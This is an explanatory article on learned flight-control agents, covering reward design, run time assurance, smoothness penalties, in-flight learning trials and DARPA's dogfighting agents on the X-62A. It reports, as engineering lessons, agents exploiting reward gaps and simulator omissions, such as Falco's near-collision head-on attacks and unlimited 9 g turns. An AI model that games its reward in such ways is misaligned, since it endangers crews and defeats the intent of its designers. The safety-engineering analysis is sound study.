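# Unpredictable behaviour of learned flight-control agents and the safety systems that contain it during rapid retraining

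## How a learned agent flies an aircraft

A learned flight-control agent is software that chooses an aircraft's manoeuvres using a rule it acquired in training, called its policy. Engineers write the rules of a conventional autopilot themselves and can explain each term. A learned agent's policy is usually a neural network with a large set of numerical weights, which a training program adjusted step by step until the results scored well. Such agents have flown small drones and full-size fighters, including the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School uses as a test bed.

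Learned flight-control agents sometimes manoeuvre in ways that their engineers and pilots did not expect. Test teams have nonetheless changed them within hours and flown them again, because a separate safety system monitors the aircraft and overrides the agent near set limits. Confidence in this arrangement should depend partly on the safety system and partly on the agent's likely behaviour, which results from how it learned.

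### Training by reward

Most of these agents are trained by trial and error, a method called reinforcement learning. In *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection* (2024), for example, Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues trained networks to steer one spacecraft around another and inspect it from all sides. They then tried the networks on quadrotors (drones with four rotors) that flew scaled-down versions of the same paths inside a cage. At each step the network receives an observation, which in the simplest version is six numbers giving the craft's position and velocity in three dimensions. It returns an action, the thrust along each of three axes. The mapping from observation to action is called the policy. The simulator works out where the craft goes next and computes a reward. The reward is 0.1 for each of the 99 points on the other craft's surface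 that the network inspects, minus 0.1 for every metre per second of velocity change, which represents fuel use. The training program then adjusts the network's weights so that actions that led to more reward become more likely.

That reward specifies what counts as success but leaves the agent to find its own path. Dunlap and colleagues trained twenty networks and picked four to fly. Two circled the other craft, as expected, while the two that had earned the most reward flew a more complicated and more efficient route. This freedom is the method's attraction and also the first source of surprise, because a manoeuvre that no pilot would think of can earn as much reward as one from the textbook.

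Training of this kind takes thousands to millions of interactions, according to Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022) in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control*. Early in training the policy is hardly better than random and would crash too many real aircraft, so it is trained in a simulator. Simulators are also fast. *Crazyflow* (2026) describes one for small drones that runs on graphics processors. In one demonstration, the program trained a stabilising policy and sent it to a drone that was already falling, all in under half a second. The drone recovered in 17 of 20 attempts.

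An agent trained in simulation faces the sim-to-real gap, the difference between the simulator and the real aircraft and its surroundings. Its policy can exploit an error in the simulator as readily as real aerodynamics, because the reward does not distinguish between them. One common remedy is domain randomisation, in which engineers vary simulator properties such as mass, drag or delays during training so that the agent copes with a range of conditions. Another is to approach flight in stages. *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning* (Search, 2025) describes how teams in Air Combat Evolution, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, moved from software simulation to simulation with the real hardware connected, and only then to live flight.

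### What the agent commands

An F-16 is unstable by design. Its airframe would not return to steady flight on its own after a gust, so a computer between the stick and the control surfaces continually corrects it. Search, an Air Force test pilot, repeats the saying that an F-16 pilot sends a "request" to this computer rather than really flying the aircraft. DARPA's agents made the same sort of request, through stick, rudder and throttle.

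A learned agent on the X-62A usually commands a roll rate and a load factor. Load factor is lift divided by weight, and the crew feel it as g. It is 1 in steady level flight. At 2 everyone on board feels twice as heavy, and when it is negative the crew lift out of their seats against the straps. In *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024), a network trained by reinforcement learning outputs these two quantities and a throttle setting in a simulation of the X-62A. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the real aircraft carries out the commands. One module converts the load factor into a pitch rate. Lower control layers receive this pitch rate and the original roll rate, and work out how far the elevator, ailerons and rudder must move.

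This division of labour removes the danger that the agent will fail to keep an unstable airframe balanced, because the agent only requests a roll rate and a load factor, and proven control laws do the balancing. The agent's requests can still send a perfectly stabilised F-16 into the ground.

Some agents also replace the lower-level control laws. *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (van Hamersveld, Smeur and Kriachko, 2026) describes flights of a drone whose network commands the throttle and control surfaces directly, bypassing the low-level autopilot. Search had judged direct control of the surfaces unlikely to succeed. The drone shows that it can work on a small aircraft, but is weak evidence about an unstable fighter. On an aircraft of any size, an agent with direct control has no older control law between its bad outputs and the surfaces.

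### The arithmetic of a turn

The flight envelope is the range of speed, height, attitude and load within which an aircraft may fly. Two equations show how an agent moves an aircraft around inside it using little more than bank angle and load factor. Singletary and colleagues use them in their model of the X-62A:

heading rate = (g × load factor × sin bank) / (speed × cos pitch)

pitch rate = (g / speed) × (load factor × cos bank − cos pitch)

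Here g is the acceleration of gravity, 9.81 metres per second squared, and the rates are in radians per second. The model treats the aircraft as a point that moves through still air exactly where its nose points. This is accurate enough for most turns but crude for a fighter near a stall.

Suppose an aircraft is flying at 200 metres per second, banked at 60 degrees, with its nose level. The nose stays level only if the pitch rate is zero, so load factor × cos 60° must equal 1, which gives a load factor of 2. The heading rate is then 9.81 × 2 × 0.866 / 200 = 0.085 radians per second, or about 4.9 degrees per second. A full circle takes 74 seconds and has a radius of about 2.4 kilometres. In any such level turn, the load factor is 1 / cos bank and the heading rate is (g / speed) × tan bank.

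Now suppose the agent commands 4 g at the same bank. The heading rate doubles to 9.7 degrees per second and the nose begins to rise at 2.8 degrees per second, so changing one number has put the aircraft into a steep climbing turn. The agent can send commands like these many times a second, without the delay of an arm moving a stick.

The equations also have a symmetry that matters for crewed aircraft. Reversing the sign of the load factor and rolling the aircraft through 180 degrees leaves both rates unchanged. To drop the nose from level flight at 5.6 degrees per second, the agent can roll inverted and pull 1 g, or stay upright and push to −1 g. Both bend the flight path the same way at that moment, but the first presses the crew into their seats and the second leaves them hanging from their straps. People and airframes tolerate far less negative load than positive. Pilots roll and pull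 out of habit and for comfort, but a policy has no such reasons. Unless the designers include the crew's load in the reward or limit the command, pushing is the quicker option because it skips the roll.

### Surprising, random and still changing

People who call these agents unpredictable may mean that the output is random, that nobody can foresee it, or that the network keeps changing. These three meanings have different consequences for safety.

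The program's actions are random mostly during training, when it tries variations to find better ones. The network of Dunlap and colleagues outputs a mean and a variance for each of the three thrusts, and during training the simulator draws each thrust at random from the resulting distribution. In the flight experiments, they used only the mean and did no further training. A network used this way always returns the same command for the same observation.

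A learned agent can still surprise its makers. Van Hamersveld and colleagues report that their drone made an aggressive manoeuvre after it had passed its target. Every training episode had ended at the moment of a hit or a miss, so training had never rewarded or penalised anything the policy did afterwards. The network still computed its commands from its observations, not at random, but in a situation that training had never covered. Engineers would not have been warned by reading the network's weights, which the US Federal Aviation Administration's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) describes as often inscrutable to human review. They find out what a network does by running it, and they can run it in only a tiny share of the situations it might meet. Wind and sensor errors also make the observations slightly different on every flight, so even a frozen network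 may fly the same test differently each time.

The FAA separates "learned" systems, which stay fixed in operation, from "learning" systems, which keep changing during operation. It regards learning systems as a research topic, since nobody can qualify each version before it flies. Small drones already learn in flight. In *Learning Agile Quadrotor Flight in the Real World* (2026), a quadrotor updated its policy as it flew and tripled its speed within 100 seconds of flying time. *Learning on the Fly* (2025) describes a method partway between in-flight learning and ordinary retraining, in which a simulator runs alongside the real flight. Two or three policy updates were enough to compensate for a wind that was not in the original training.

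Fighter programmes retrain the network on the ground and keep it frozen in flight. After landing, engineers change the reward, the simulator or the training conditions, check the new version in simulation and fly it again. This retraining cycle can take less than a day in a fast programme. For civil aircraft, the FAA expects every new version to undergo separate safety assurance, and it acknowledges that this limits how often a developer can issue one. EASA (2026), the European Union's aviation safety agency, has only now brought reinforcement learning into its guidance framework, in a draft that was open for comment until 12 August 2026.

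### Run time assurance and the safety pilot

A team that had to verify each network from scratch could not fly a new one the next morning. Run time assurance avoids this delay by using a separate system that watches a controller in operation and changes or replaces its commands when safety requires. In the tutorial *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022) describe the usual parts as a monitor and a backup controller. The design does not depend on how the main controller works, which may be a human, an autopilot or a neural network. They argue that engineers therefore need not verify the safety system again when the main controller changes. They do not offer run time assurance as a substitute for having some confidence in the main controller itself.

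The safety system can intervene by switching or by filtering. A switching system leaves the agent in control until the last safe moment, then flies a prepared backup manoeuvre that brings the aircraft to a safe condition. Some switching systems hand control back at once, and others wait until the aircraft meets a set condition. A filtering system continuously adjusts the agent's commands, changing them as little as it can. If an agent dives towards a minimum height, a switching system might roll the wings level and pull up hard, while a filter would begin to shallow the dive earlier and might leave the agent free to turn. Switching is simpler but abrupt, and near a limit it can alternate rapidly between the agent and the backup controller. Filtering is smoother and suits aircraft that have to work close to their limits, but it needs more mathematics, often control barrier functions, which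 are conditions on how fast the aircraft may approach a limit.

Either kind has to act before anything has gone wrong. The tutorial gives the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not hit the wall but can no longer avoid it, since even hard braking would take some 125 metres. The monitor therefore has to check whether the backup manoeuvre, started now, would keep the aircraft inside its limits, not just whether the aircraft is inside them already. This check needs a model of the aircraft, and Hobbs and colleagues say the guarantee is void if the real aircraft departs far enough from that model. The claim that the network does not matter therefore needs qualifying. Retraining leaves the safety system's logic unchanged, but a new policy may take the aircraft into states where the model is poor, or trigger the backup far more often than its predecessor did.

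Test aircraft therefore carry more than one layer of protection. In their flight-test analysis for a planned formation flight with the X-62A or a Learjet, Hobbs and colleagues put a filter around the network to prevent collisions and keep the aircraft within its airspace. The test aircraft's own safety trips formed the outer layer. They disconnect an experimental controller when the aircraft reaches a set limit on, for example, angle of attack, airspeed, roll rate or load factor. These limits are tighter than those of the aircraft's full flight envelope, which gives the safety pilot room to recover.

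The safety pilot flies the aircraft to the range and between tests, watches while the agent flies, and can take control at any time. The analysis treats the pilot as a further, nondeterministic run time assurance system and lists ways the pilot might fail, including distraction by the autonomous behaviour, disorientation and loss of consciousness under g. An agent's more surprising manoeuvres could cause all three, so the pilot, who is the last safety layer, may be least able to take over when a takeover is most needed.

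Each flight programme has to explain why its agent behaved unexpectedly, whether because of the reward, the simulator or a situation missing from training. It also has to state what its safety system guarantees and which assumptions about the aircraft those guarantees depend on. Finally, it has to report how many demands (occasions when the safety system had to act) occurred in flight, and across how many versions of the agent, because a flight record without any demands cannot show whether the safety system works well.

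## Learned low-level control on drones and research aircraft

When a network commands motors or control surfaces directly, the typical unexpected behaviour is a command that oscillates many times a second while the aircraft hardly moves. Neuroflight, a neural-network controller for quadrotors, followed a pilot's requested rotation rates fairly well in simulation. Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues (2020) report in *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning* that on the real drone its commands oscillated so strongly that the motors could overheat, and some versions could not fly.

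### Why nearly identical observations produce different commands

Mysore and colleagues reproduced the problem in a task with no aerodynamics or noise, where an agent had to keep a point on a target. The agent observed the gap between the two, and the point moved by exactly the amount commanded, so the ideal command equalled the gap. The trained agents instead behaved almost like a switch, pushing hard one way when the gap was positive and hard the other way when it was negative. Near the target, a tiny change in the observation flipped the command from one extreme to the other.

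Training produces such switches because the reward usually measures how closely the aircraft follows its target. A stronger command closes the gap to the target sooner and brings more reward, while a large change from one command to the next carries no penalty. Training also relies on an estimate of how much reward each command will eventually bring. Errors in that estimate tend to push the policy towards extreme outputs, according to *Redesigning Regularization for Effective Policy Smoothing* (Kobayashi and Yamanaka, 2026).

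An equation in Ahn, Lee and colleagues (2026), *Revisiting Temporal Regularization for Smooth Control in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, separates the two ways in which a command can change:

rate of change of command = slope × rate of change of true state + slope × rate of change of sensor noise

The slope is how much the command changes for a small change in the observation. Suppose it is 10% of full command for each degree per second of measured roll rate, and the aircraft is rolling at a constant rate. The first term is then zero, but if the sensor error flips between +0.5 and −0.5 degrees per second, the second term makes the command jump by 10% of full command at every flip. A simulator with perfect sensors has no second term, so a steep slope does not lower the policy's score there.

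Leaving motor lag out of a simulator can hide a policy's tendency to overshoot. *Physics-Aware End-to-End Deep Reinforcement Learning for Quadcopter Control with Actuator Dynamics* (2026) describes a simulated quadrotor with a time step of 0.005 seconds and a motor lag of 0.076 seconds, which is the time the motors need to complete 63% of a commanded change. If the motors are pushing fully one way when the policy reverses its command, they keep pushing that way for 0.076 × ln 2 = 0.053 seconds, or more than ten steps. Without lag in the simulator, the reversal takes effect at once, and a switch-like policy can stop the drone close to its target. On the real drone, the same policy overshoots, reverses late and overshoots again.

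Delayed observations have a similar effect, because the policy keeps correcting an error that no longer exists. In *Quadrotor Morpho-Transition* (2025), the policy for a quadrotor that lands on wheels could not transfer from simulation to hardware until the simulator included motor behaviour and a 20-millisecond observation delay. *Vision-Guided Outdoor Flight and Obstacle Evasion via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes more generally that jerky movement can be optimal in an idealised simulator but still strain real rotors. One remedy is therefore to add lag, noise and delay to the simulator, often with domain randomisation.

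Smoothing an already trained network's output with a filter, as engineers would with a conventional controller, can make control worse. Mysore and colleagues tried several filters on their point-and-target problem. Two caused slight overshoot and oscillation, and a third caused a complete loss of control. A filter adds lag, and the network had never trained with one.

### Penalising abrupt commands

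Their alternative, called CAPS, adds two penalties to training:

time penalty = distance between policy(state now) and policy(next state)

similarity penalty = distance between policy(state now) and policy(a similar state)

The program multiplies two penalties by chosen weights and subtracts them from the quantity that training maximises. The first penalty discourages sudden changes in the agent's commands during a flight. The second discourages differences between the agent's commands in the current state and in a similar state, which the program draws at random from a normal distribution around the current one, with a spread that matches the expected sensor noise. This makes the commands less sensitive to changes in state in every direction, including directions that noise-free simulated flight would never cover.

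Mysore and colleagues then flew the trained networks on a quadrotor. The CAPS figures are averages over ten separately trained networks, while the Neuroflight figures come from the single best network its developers had produced.

| Controller in flight | Tracking error (degrees per second) | Current (amps) | Smoothness score × 1,000 (lower is smoother) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional controller | 5.01 | 8.07 | 0.4 |
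| Neuroflight | 5.19 | 22.87 | 4.3 |
| Time penalty only | 7.82 | 7.59 | 1.10 |
| Similarity penalty only | 14.85 | 4.59 | 0.37 |
| Both penalties (CAPS) | 9.28 | 4.86 | 0.16 |

CAPS cut the current by 79% compared with Neuroflight, and all ten of its networks were fit to fly, whereas only a handful of Neuroflight's had been. However, CAPS had nearly twice the tracking error. The conventional controller also tracked better than any of the networks, so the experiment is evidence that penalties make learned control usable, but not that learned control was the best choice for this drone.

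Checks made only on the ground can miss how rough the control will be in flight. With the time penalty alone, the networks scored 0.056 in simulation and 1.10 in flight, about twenty times rougher. With both penalties, the score still rose almost eightfold, from 0.021 to 0.16.

Later quadrotor projects have adopted the idea in different forms. *Equivariant Reinforcement Learning Frameworks for Quadrotor Low-Level Control* (2025) uses both penalties and adds a third on the size of the command. *Embodiment-conditioned Generalist Control for Multirotor Aerial Robots* (2026) instead penalises command changes through the reward. For policies that will fly real aircraft, it increases this penalty and relaxes the reward for precise tracking, so that the policy is rewarded less for correcting small errors in the simulator. Kobayashi and Yamanaka are sceptical of smoothing through the reward because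 the effect depends heavily on the other reward terms.

Researchers disagree more about the similarity penalty. Kwak and Hwang (2026), in *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States*, object that the system may not be able to reach randomly drawn "similar" states. Their method compares each command with the one predicted from the previous state, using only states that occurred in training. It also penalises changes in the rate at which the command changes, so rapid reversals are penalised heavily and a steady increase hardly at all.

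Ahn and colleagues go further and drop the similarity penalty. If two states can both lead to the same next state, the time penalty pulls the commands at both towards the command at that next state, and so towards each other. They prove that the average squared difference between such a pair of commands is at most twice the average squared time penalty. Their method starts the penalty at zero and raises it steadily, so the policy learns the task before it learns to be smooth. Across five simulated tasks, it cut the smoothness score (lower is smoother) by 63.2% on average, without the loss of performance that stronger smoothing often brings.

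This seems to contradict the CAPS flights, where commands were about seven times rougher with the time penalty alone than with both penalties. But the proof covers only states that share a next state, and Ahn and colleagues acknowledge that the benefit may weaken where few states do. Their hardware tests used a robot arm, so the quadrotor flights are more direct evidence for aircraft. Those flights support keeping both penalties.

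Most methods reduce how abruptly a policy responds on average over a batch of training data, which can leave a very steep response in a few states. Kobayashi and Yamanaka give the worst cases extra weight. On a four-legged robot, the resulting policy walked more smoothly and coped better with sudden changes in the commanded speed. For an aircraft, a good average is weak evidence of safety because a single extreme command can cause a crash.

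Smoothness penalties also have little effect in situations that never come up in training. The interceptor drone of van Hamersveld and colleagues avoided erratic commands and high rotation rates as it approached its target. In three of six flights against a stationary virtual target, it manoeuvred aggressively after passing the target to try to bring it back into view. The policy was still pursuing the target, as it had been trained to do. A low smoothness score would not have predicted the manoeuvre.

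### Learning in flight on a crewed jet

All of these networks had stopped learning before take-off. In November 2022 the German Aerospace Center (DLR) and Delft University of Technology began testing a controller that learned during flight, on a Cessna Citation II business jet with pilots on board. Konatala, Milz and colleagues (2024), in *Flight Testing Reinforcement Learning based Online Adaptive Flight Control Laws on CS-25 Class Aircraft*, describe the flights as the first of their kind on an aircraft certified under the European rules for large aeroplanes.

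The controller was not a neural network. The team chose a simpler form of reinforcement learning because it needs less data and has fewer parameters, which engineers can interpret. It first estimates a local model of the aircraft:

next change in motion ≈ F × latest change in motion + G × change in control surfaces

F describes how the motion develops by itself, and G describes how strongly the elevator, ailerons or rudder affect it. The controller also keeps an estimate of future cost, where cost is a weighted sum of the squared error in pitch or roll rate and the squared surface deflection. At each step it picks the surface movement that should minimise total future cost, which is equivalent to maximising reward.

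The controller started every trial with no information about the aircraft, and after each one the team erased what it had learned. For about the first 20 seconds, the computer moved the control surfaces in a preset pattern to estimate F and G. In the early trials it then froze these values, trained the policy, froze that too and tested it. In the later trials it estimated the values, trained the policy and tested it all at the same time, so the policy kept changing while it flew the aircraft.

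To limit risk, the team had the controller handle only pitch or only roll in any one trial, with the other surfaces held still. It followed gentle preprogrammed commands chosen to keep the airspeed nearly constant, and acted through an experimental fly-by-wire system that had already passed certification tests. Engineers could disengage or reset the controller from one onboard station and see its data live on another. A "watchdog" compared the motion the learned model predicted with the motion the sensors measured. If the two diverged, engineers had to decide whether to intervene, whereas a full run time assurance system would start a backup manoeuvre automatically.

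*Verification & Validation (V&V) of Reinforcement Learning based Online Adaptive Flight Control* (Konatala, Müller and colleagues, 2024) lists 36 trials up to December 2023 and marks seven as failures. Five of the failures came in the first ten trials, when the controller learned in separate stages. The team switched to continuous learning in August 2023, and the next eleven trials succeeded, as did 13 of the 15 in December. Continuous learning explains only part of the improvement, because the team was also correcting its test inputs and timings over the same period.

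"Success" was also a fairly generous label, since six of the 29 successful trials were recorded as oscillating. Giving tracking errors more weight in the cost function improved tracking but made the elevator oscillate more, the same trade-off seen on the quadrotor.

The most serious failures occurred in two pitch trials in November 2022. A downward elevator deflection should pitch the nose down, but the controller had estimated G, the elevator's effect on the aircraft's motion, with the wrong sign. It therefore moved the elevator the wrong way, which increased the error it was trying to correct, and the aircraft entered what Konatala and colleagues call an "off-nominal" flight condition. They suspect sensor noise and delay. The model updated 1,000 times a second, and the aircraft's motion changes so little in a millisecond that noise can obscure the change. The angle-of-attack reading also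 arrived about 100 milliseconds late, while the elevator position arrived in under one.

Three roll trials also failed in the early stages. In two of them the aircraft drifted away from level flight after learning phases that had upset it or ended too soon. The two December failures came when the pilots extended the flaps to 40 degrees and retracted them while the controller was learning. The controller had coped with 40 degrees of flap set beforehand, and with changes to 15 degrees made while it was learning. Konatala and colleagues still count adaptation to a changed aircraft as validated, citing a 15-degree trial. The record supports a narrower conclusion, that the controller adapts to moderate changes and can fail on large ones. Large and sudden changes, such as damage or a jammed control surface, are the reason for wanting such a controller.

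Lockheed Martin has tested a more conservative arrangement on the X-62A with the US Air Force Test Pilot School. *Skunk Works® Demos Revolutionary Adaptive Flight Control* describes a system called SAFE, which adds real-time corrections to a baseline control system. Engineers fixed the baseline laws before the flight, and only the corrections changed in the air. The company uses the phrase "learn-on-the-fly" but leaves online learning of flight-control errors to the "next iteration". The flights are therefore evidence that the X-62A can carry an adaptive add-on, but not that it has flown with a policy learned from scratch, as the Citation has. The company does not give the number of flights, the limits on the corrections or an account of failures, so its tests add little to the safety record.

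### The check that in-flight learning removes

In-flight learning skips the simulation check that a policy retrained on the ground gets before it controls an aircraft. The Citation's continuous version updated its policy at every step of a 1,000-hertz loop and applied each update without testing it first.

Engineers can still test the learning procedure. Konatala and colleagues used a search program to vary the simulated Citation's balance, inertia and aerodynamics, mostly by up to 10%, until it found the version that the controller handled worst. They then retuned the controller on that version. But the result depends on the simulator, and the team had no accurate models of the Citation's sensors, the suspected source of the reversed elevator commands. The team also had to skip a planned simulation with the flight hardware connected, and left four of its 15 design requirements unchecked,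 including behaviour in turbulence and after an engine failure. Theory on the stability margins of adaptive controllers is limited, and as of 2024 the FAA had certified none of these controllers for use in US airspace.

Learning in stages gave poorer results but had one advantage here. The computer froze F and G before the controller took over the elevator, which left time for a simple check. Engineers know which way an elevator pitches an aircraft, so checking the sign of G could have stopped both reversed trials before they began. Continuous learning has no such pause, so the check has to become a permanent limit on what the algorithm may learn. Konatala and colleagues suggest a similar measure, a penalty on sign reversals within the estimation.

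A separate safety system could catch what such limits miss, as long as it does not use the aircraft model of the controller it supervises. In the two reversed trials, a backup manoeuvre computed from the learned G would also have moved the elevator the wrong way.

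## The dogfighting agents of 2020 to 2024

Unlike the Citation's controller, the agents that have flown dogfights in the X-62A do not learn in flight. They grew out of the AlphaDogfight Trials, a contest in simulation that DARPA held between November 2019 and August 2020 to find out whether software could learn close-range air combat. DARPA's Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme then put the same kind of agent in a real jet.

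### A contest with simple rules

*AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) describes the simulator and practice opponents that the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) built for the contest. Eight teams entered, including Lockheed Martin, a university research institute and several small companies. Each team's agent flew a simulated F-16 against one other F-16. The practice opponents ranged from "Zombie", which flew straight and level at a fixed speed, to an agent that had learned by fighting earlier versions of itself.

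The simulator had no bullets. As Pope, Ide and colleagues explain in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021), an aircraft did damage whenever its opponent was within one degree of its nose and between 500 and 3,000 feet away:

damage per second = (3,000 − distance in feet) / 2,500

At a range of 1,000 feet, the damage rate was 0.8 per second, four times the rate at 2,500 feet. An aircraft lost when its health reached zero or when it dropped below an altitude of 1,000 feet, which pilots call the hard deck. If neither aircraft had lost after 300 seconds, the fight was a draw.

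Heron Systems, a company of about 30 people, won the final with an agent called Falco. On 20 August 2020 Falco fought an F-16 instructor pilot, call sign Banger, and won all five fights. In The War Zone's *Navy F/A-18 Squadron Commander's Take On AI Repeatedly Beating Real Pilot*, the commander counted 15 valid gun shots by Falco and none by the pilot.

Falco had large advantages. It received the exact position and motion of both aircraft, while the pilot looked through a virtual-reality headset and felt no g-forces. The score is good evidence that an agent could master this simulation, but much weaker evidence of how it would perform in real air combat.

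### How the reward led to head-on attacks

Fighter pilots usually try to get behind an opponent before they shoot. Falco instead turned straight towards the other aircraft, fired as the two closed head-on, and broke away at the last moment. It sometimes came within 100 feet of a collision, according to the Center for Public Integrity.

Heron had not programmed this tactic. Its vice president, Brett Darcey, said in Overt Defense's *Exclusive Interview* (2020) that the reward depended mainly on the agent's distance from the target and the angle between its nose and the target. Falco trained against a league of other agents for about five weeks, which amounted to 31 years of simulated flying. Darcey thinks that conventional turning fights began to end in draws once all the agents flew them well. Agents that opened with a head-on shot then won more often, and Heron kept the winners.

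Lockheed Martin's agent, which came second, used a reward that makes the mechanism easier to follow. Pope and colleagues trained three policies separately. They then trained another network, the selector, to choose between them ten times a second. Their rewards use two angles. The track angle is how far the target lies off the agent's nose, and the adverse angle is how far the agent lies off the target's tail. One policy, called Control Zone, earned a reward for position that depended on both angles and comes to roughly:

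behind the target: 1 − track angle / 180

ahead of the target: −1

For the other two policies, called shooters, the designers replaced this with a reward that depended on the track angle alone:

−(track angle / 180)^(4/9)

When the two aircraft flew nose to nose and the agent pointed exactly at its target, Control Zone received −1, the lowest possible value, and could improve on it only by getting behind the target. A shooter received 0, the highest possible value, just as it would from directly behind, because the designers had left one angle out of its reward. It therefore gained no reward for getting behind the target first. All three policies also gained reward for scoring hits and lost reward for entering the opponent's gun cone, so a head-on attack was still penalised. Pope and colleagues report that the shooters nonetheless learned to attack from all sides, including head on.

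Designers add intermediate rewards despite such side effects because an untrained agent hardly ever gets its nose within a degree of a moving target, and would learn almost nothing if rewarded only for the final score. DeMay and colleagues warn that these intermediate rewards are prone to encourage unintended behaviour. They trained their own agents by combining fights against earlier versions of the agents with a curriculum, a series of easier tasks that gradually approaches the real one.

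Training conditions can distort tactics too. Pope and colleagues gave both aircraft ten times the normal health during training, so that the policies would spend more time within gun range. They suspect this led the agent to put a good position for the next pass ahead of immediate damage. In the final against Falco, their agent appeared to break off its attacks inside 800 feet while Falco kept attacking. It scored 7% more shots than Falco, but from further away, and many fights ended with Falco nearly out of health. The agent did not observe its opponent's health, so it could not adapt when one more shot would have won.

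### Safety rules that the simulator left out

In training, US Air Force pilots must stay at least 500 feet from each other and may not take gun shots at angles above 135 degrees, which rules out shots from ahead. The AlphaDogfight simulator enforced neither rule. Colonel Daniel Javorsek, who managed ACE at the time, told Aviation Week that both aircraft, including the human pilot's, routinely broke these limits (*DARPA: AI's Dogfighting Win Shows Potential For Teaming With Humans*).

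The Navy also prohibits gun shots from ahead in training because of the risk of collision. The squadron commander estimated that a head-on pass leaves about three seconds to aim, shoot and avoid the other aircraft. Pilots cannot practise the shot, so few would think of using it. Banger similarly argued that the training rules build habits that an agent can exploit.

These rules would not apply in a real fight, where a head-on shot might be worth the risk. But a pilot who destroys an enemy at very close range may fly into the wreckage. The contest did not model this danger, since aircraft lost health only from gun damage or from flying below the hard deck. Falco's tactic suited the contest but would have been unacceptable on a training flight with people on board.

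The early simulations also lacked any rule against overloading the airframe. Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, who later managed ACE, said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* that developers did not at first teach the agents how "not to break the airplane", but added this before the live flights. In a level turn at 250 metres per second, going from 7 to 9 g raises the turn rate from 15.6 to 20.1 degrees per second, and the aircraft that turns faster gets its nose on target first. Without a structural limit or a penalty, an agent therefore had reason to pull as hard as the simulator allowed. In the last fight against Banger, both simulated aircraft held 9 g for a prolonged period, whereas the Navy commander recalled going home for a nap after holding 9 g for about 30 seconds in a centrifuge.

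An agent does not always learn to follow a rule built into its simulator. An agent that crossed the hard deck, the minimum altitude, lost the fight, yet Heron's lead developer, Benjamin Bell, told Aviation Week that in earlier trials Heron's agents had crossed it in almost half of defensive situations. Heron made avoiding the hard deck its main aim for the final. When Banger took the fifth fight down to the hard deck, Falco stayed above it. Lockheed Martin's designers built in a margin by making the penalty rise steeply around 1,300 feet, 300 feet above the hard deck.

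### From the simulator to the X-62A

Shield AI, which develops software pilots, bought Heron in 2021 and became one of ACE's developers. DARPA had planned to fly the agents on small drones before F-16s, but skipped the drones once the Air Force had upgraded the X-62A. This saved a year or more, according to DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). It also meant that the sim-to-real gap first affected the agents in a crewed jet, where the crew depended on the aircraft's safety trips and the safety pilot if an agent misbehaved.

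The Air Force Research Laboratory reports 12 flights between 1 and 16 December 2022, shared between ACE and the laboratory's own programme, Autonomous Air Combat Operations (AACO). ACE's agents, which came from Shield AI, EpiSci, PhysicsAI and APL, fought simulated opponents at close range, while AACO's fought a simulated opponent beyond visual range. Hefron reported no major issues but said there were some differences from the simulated results.

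By September 2023 the ACE team had made 21 test flights and changed over 100,000 lines of flight-critical software, according to Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*. The line count is a poor measure of how much the agents changed, because retraining can alter a network's behaviour without altering any code. The number of network parameters adjusted is a more direct measure. According to Shield AI in The Aviationist's *AI Agents in Action* (2024), the team adjusted up to 8 million parameters per agent and changed more than 30,000 lines of code during a single four-week test window.

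The 21 flights very probably include the dogfights against a crewed F-16. Shield AI places the 21 in three test windows from December 2022 to September 2023, and Defense News dates the tests to December 2022, April 2023 and September 2023, with the dogfights in September. Air & Space Forces Magazine puts all 21 before the dogfights, but this does not fit a count that runs to the end of the September window. Subtracting the 12 flights of December 2022 from the 21 does not reliably give the number flown later, because the 12 also served AACO.

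The dogfights took two weeks. The agents began with defensive manoeuvres, moved on to attacks, and then flew nose-to-nose passes that brought the aircraft within 2,000 feet of each other. Officials gave a speed of 1,200 miles per hour. If that was the closing speed, the aircraft would have covered 2,000 feet in 1.1 seconds. The distance was still four times the minimum in the training rules and twenty times that of Falco's closest passes in simulation.

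Two pilots sat in the X-62A, monitoring its systems and switching between agents. Defense News reports that they never had to take over, and Kohler confirms that they did not use the safety switch during the dogfights. Colonel James Valpiani, commandant of the Test Pilot School, said there were no violations of the training rules during the campaign, according to The Debrief's *DARPA's Groundbreaking "ACE" Program and X-62A Becomes First AI-Controlled Jet to Dogfight*.

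The official announcements of the campaign give no count of automatic safety trips. A trip hands the aircraft to the safety pilot, so the crews' statement may mean that no trips occurred, but it may also refer only to the pilots' own decisions to intervene. Officials also declined to say how many dogfights the agents won.

On 2 May 2024 the Secretary of the Air Force, Frank Kendall, flew in the X-62A while several agents took turns controlling it. His flight was a public sign of confidence, but one more flight with prepared test points adds little evidence about how the agents behave after retraining.

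### One fault through the retraining cycle

Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World* illustrates the company's "fly-fix-fly" process with an agent that pilots found too aggressive when closing in for a gun shot during early test flights. An aircraft closing at 300 feet per second has about eight seconds to aim between 3,000 and 500 feet from its target, compared with 25 seconds at 100 feet per second. Closing too fast also makes it more likely to overshoot and end up in front of its target, or to hit it.

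In the debrief, the pilots suggested limiting the closing speed according to the distance from the target. Shield AI gives the rule only in outline, but the Control Zone policy of Pope and colleagues had a comparable feature. Its reward for closing on a target from behind was proportional to the closing speed, multiplied by a factor that shrank with distance:

factor = 1 / (1 + e^(−(distance in feet − 2,900) / 500))

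The factor is 0.5 at 2,900 feet and 0.018 at 900 feet, so the same closing speed earns about 1/28 of the reward at the shorter distance. This removes the incentive to rush the last part of the approach. A stricter version could also penalise any closing speed above the limit for the current distance.

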